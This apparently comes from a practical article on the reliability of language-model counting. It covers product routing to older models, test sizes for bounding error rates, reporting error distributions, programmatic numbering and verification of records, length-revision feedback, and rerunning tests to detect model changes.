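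In a reply reported by Landymore, an OpenAI employee said Voice was running on an older model, GPT-Live-1. It can pass questions to a stronger model but had not done so here, even after the user objected repeatedly. The video shows that a test of a company's best model may not apply to its product, because the product may send the question to another model. However, one video can't show how often this happens, and counting letters is a different task from counting words.

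### Checks before relying on a count

A useful test runs the whole product on inputs with the lengths and formats expected in use. Changing the separator alone can cut a model's counting capacity severalfold, so a result from a tidy list may not hold for a messy export. The test should also place relevant items in the middle of the input, not only at the ends. About 300 correct answers in a row are needed to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 1%, because a model with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting 298 lists in a row right (0.99²⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05). Only 20 correct answers in a row are consistent with an error rate of over 10%.

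Evaluation results should include the distribution of errors as well as the share of exact answers. An error of one has different consequences from the errors of exactly 100 that Gemini 3.7 Flash makes. A report could give the median error, the largest error, and the number of answers that were too high or too low, with blank replies listed separately. Round answers such as 500 are suspect because models often give them after losing count.

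Changing the instructions is unlikely to help much, at least with identical items. Dai and Fan found no prompt that gave a higher counting capacity than the plain request. It is more promising to have a program number the records before the model reads them. The model can then find record 212 by searching for its number, and the last number gives the total.

Numbering the items also lets a developer check the model's work. To count the complaints among 500 emails, the developer can ask the model to list each email's number with a label. A program then confirms that each number from 1 to 500 occurs exactly once and counts the complaint labels. If the model skips eight emails, the program can list them, whereas the developer couldn't detect the omission from a total alone. The program should take the emails from the original file, not from a copy typed by the model.

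When a model has to correct the length of its text, it helps to tell it how far off it is. Su and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise nine texts that broke their instructions. When given an explanation of what was wrong, it fixed all nine in fewer than five rounds. When told only that the text had failed, it still had three wrong after 15 rounds. But exact feedback doesn't always work. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) classifies 5,272 series of revisions that ended without a text that met both the requested word count and the other requirements. A system that must keep to a limit therefore needs a rule for what to do when revision fails, such as sending the text to a person.

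These tests need repeating, because a company can change the model behind a service. Dai and Fan report that the length at which a model loses count, together with its typical wrong answers, can identify which model a service is running. Each request takes only a few hundred characters, so a developer can run the same counting test every month and investigate if the results shift more than they usually do between runs.
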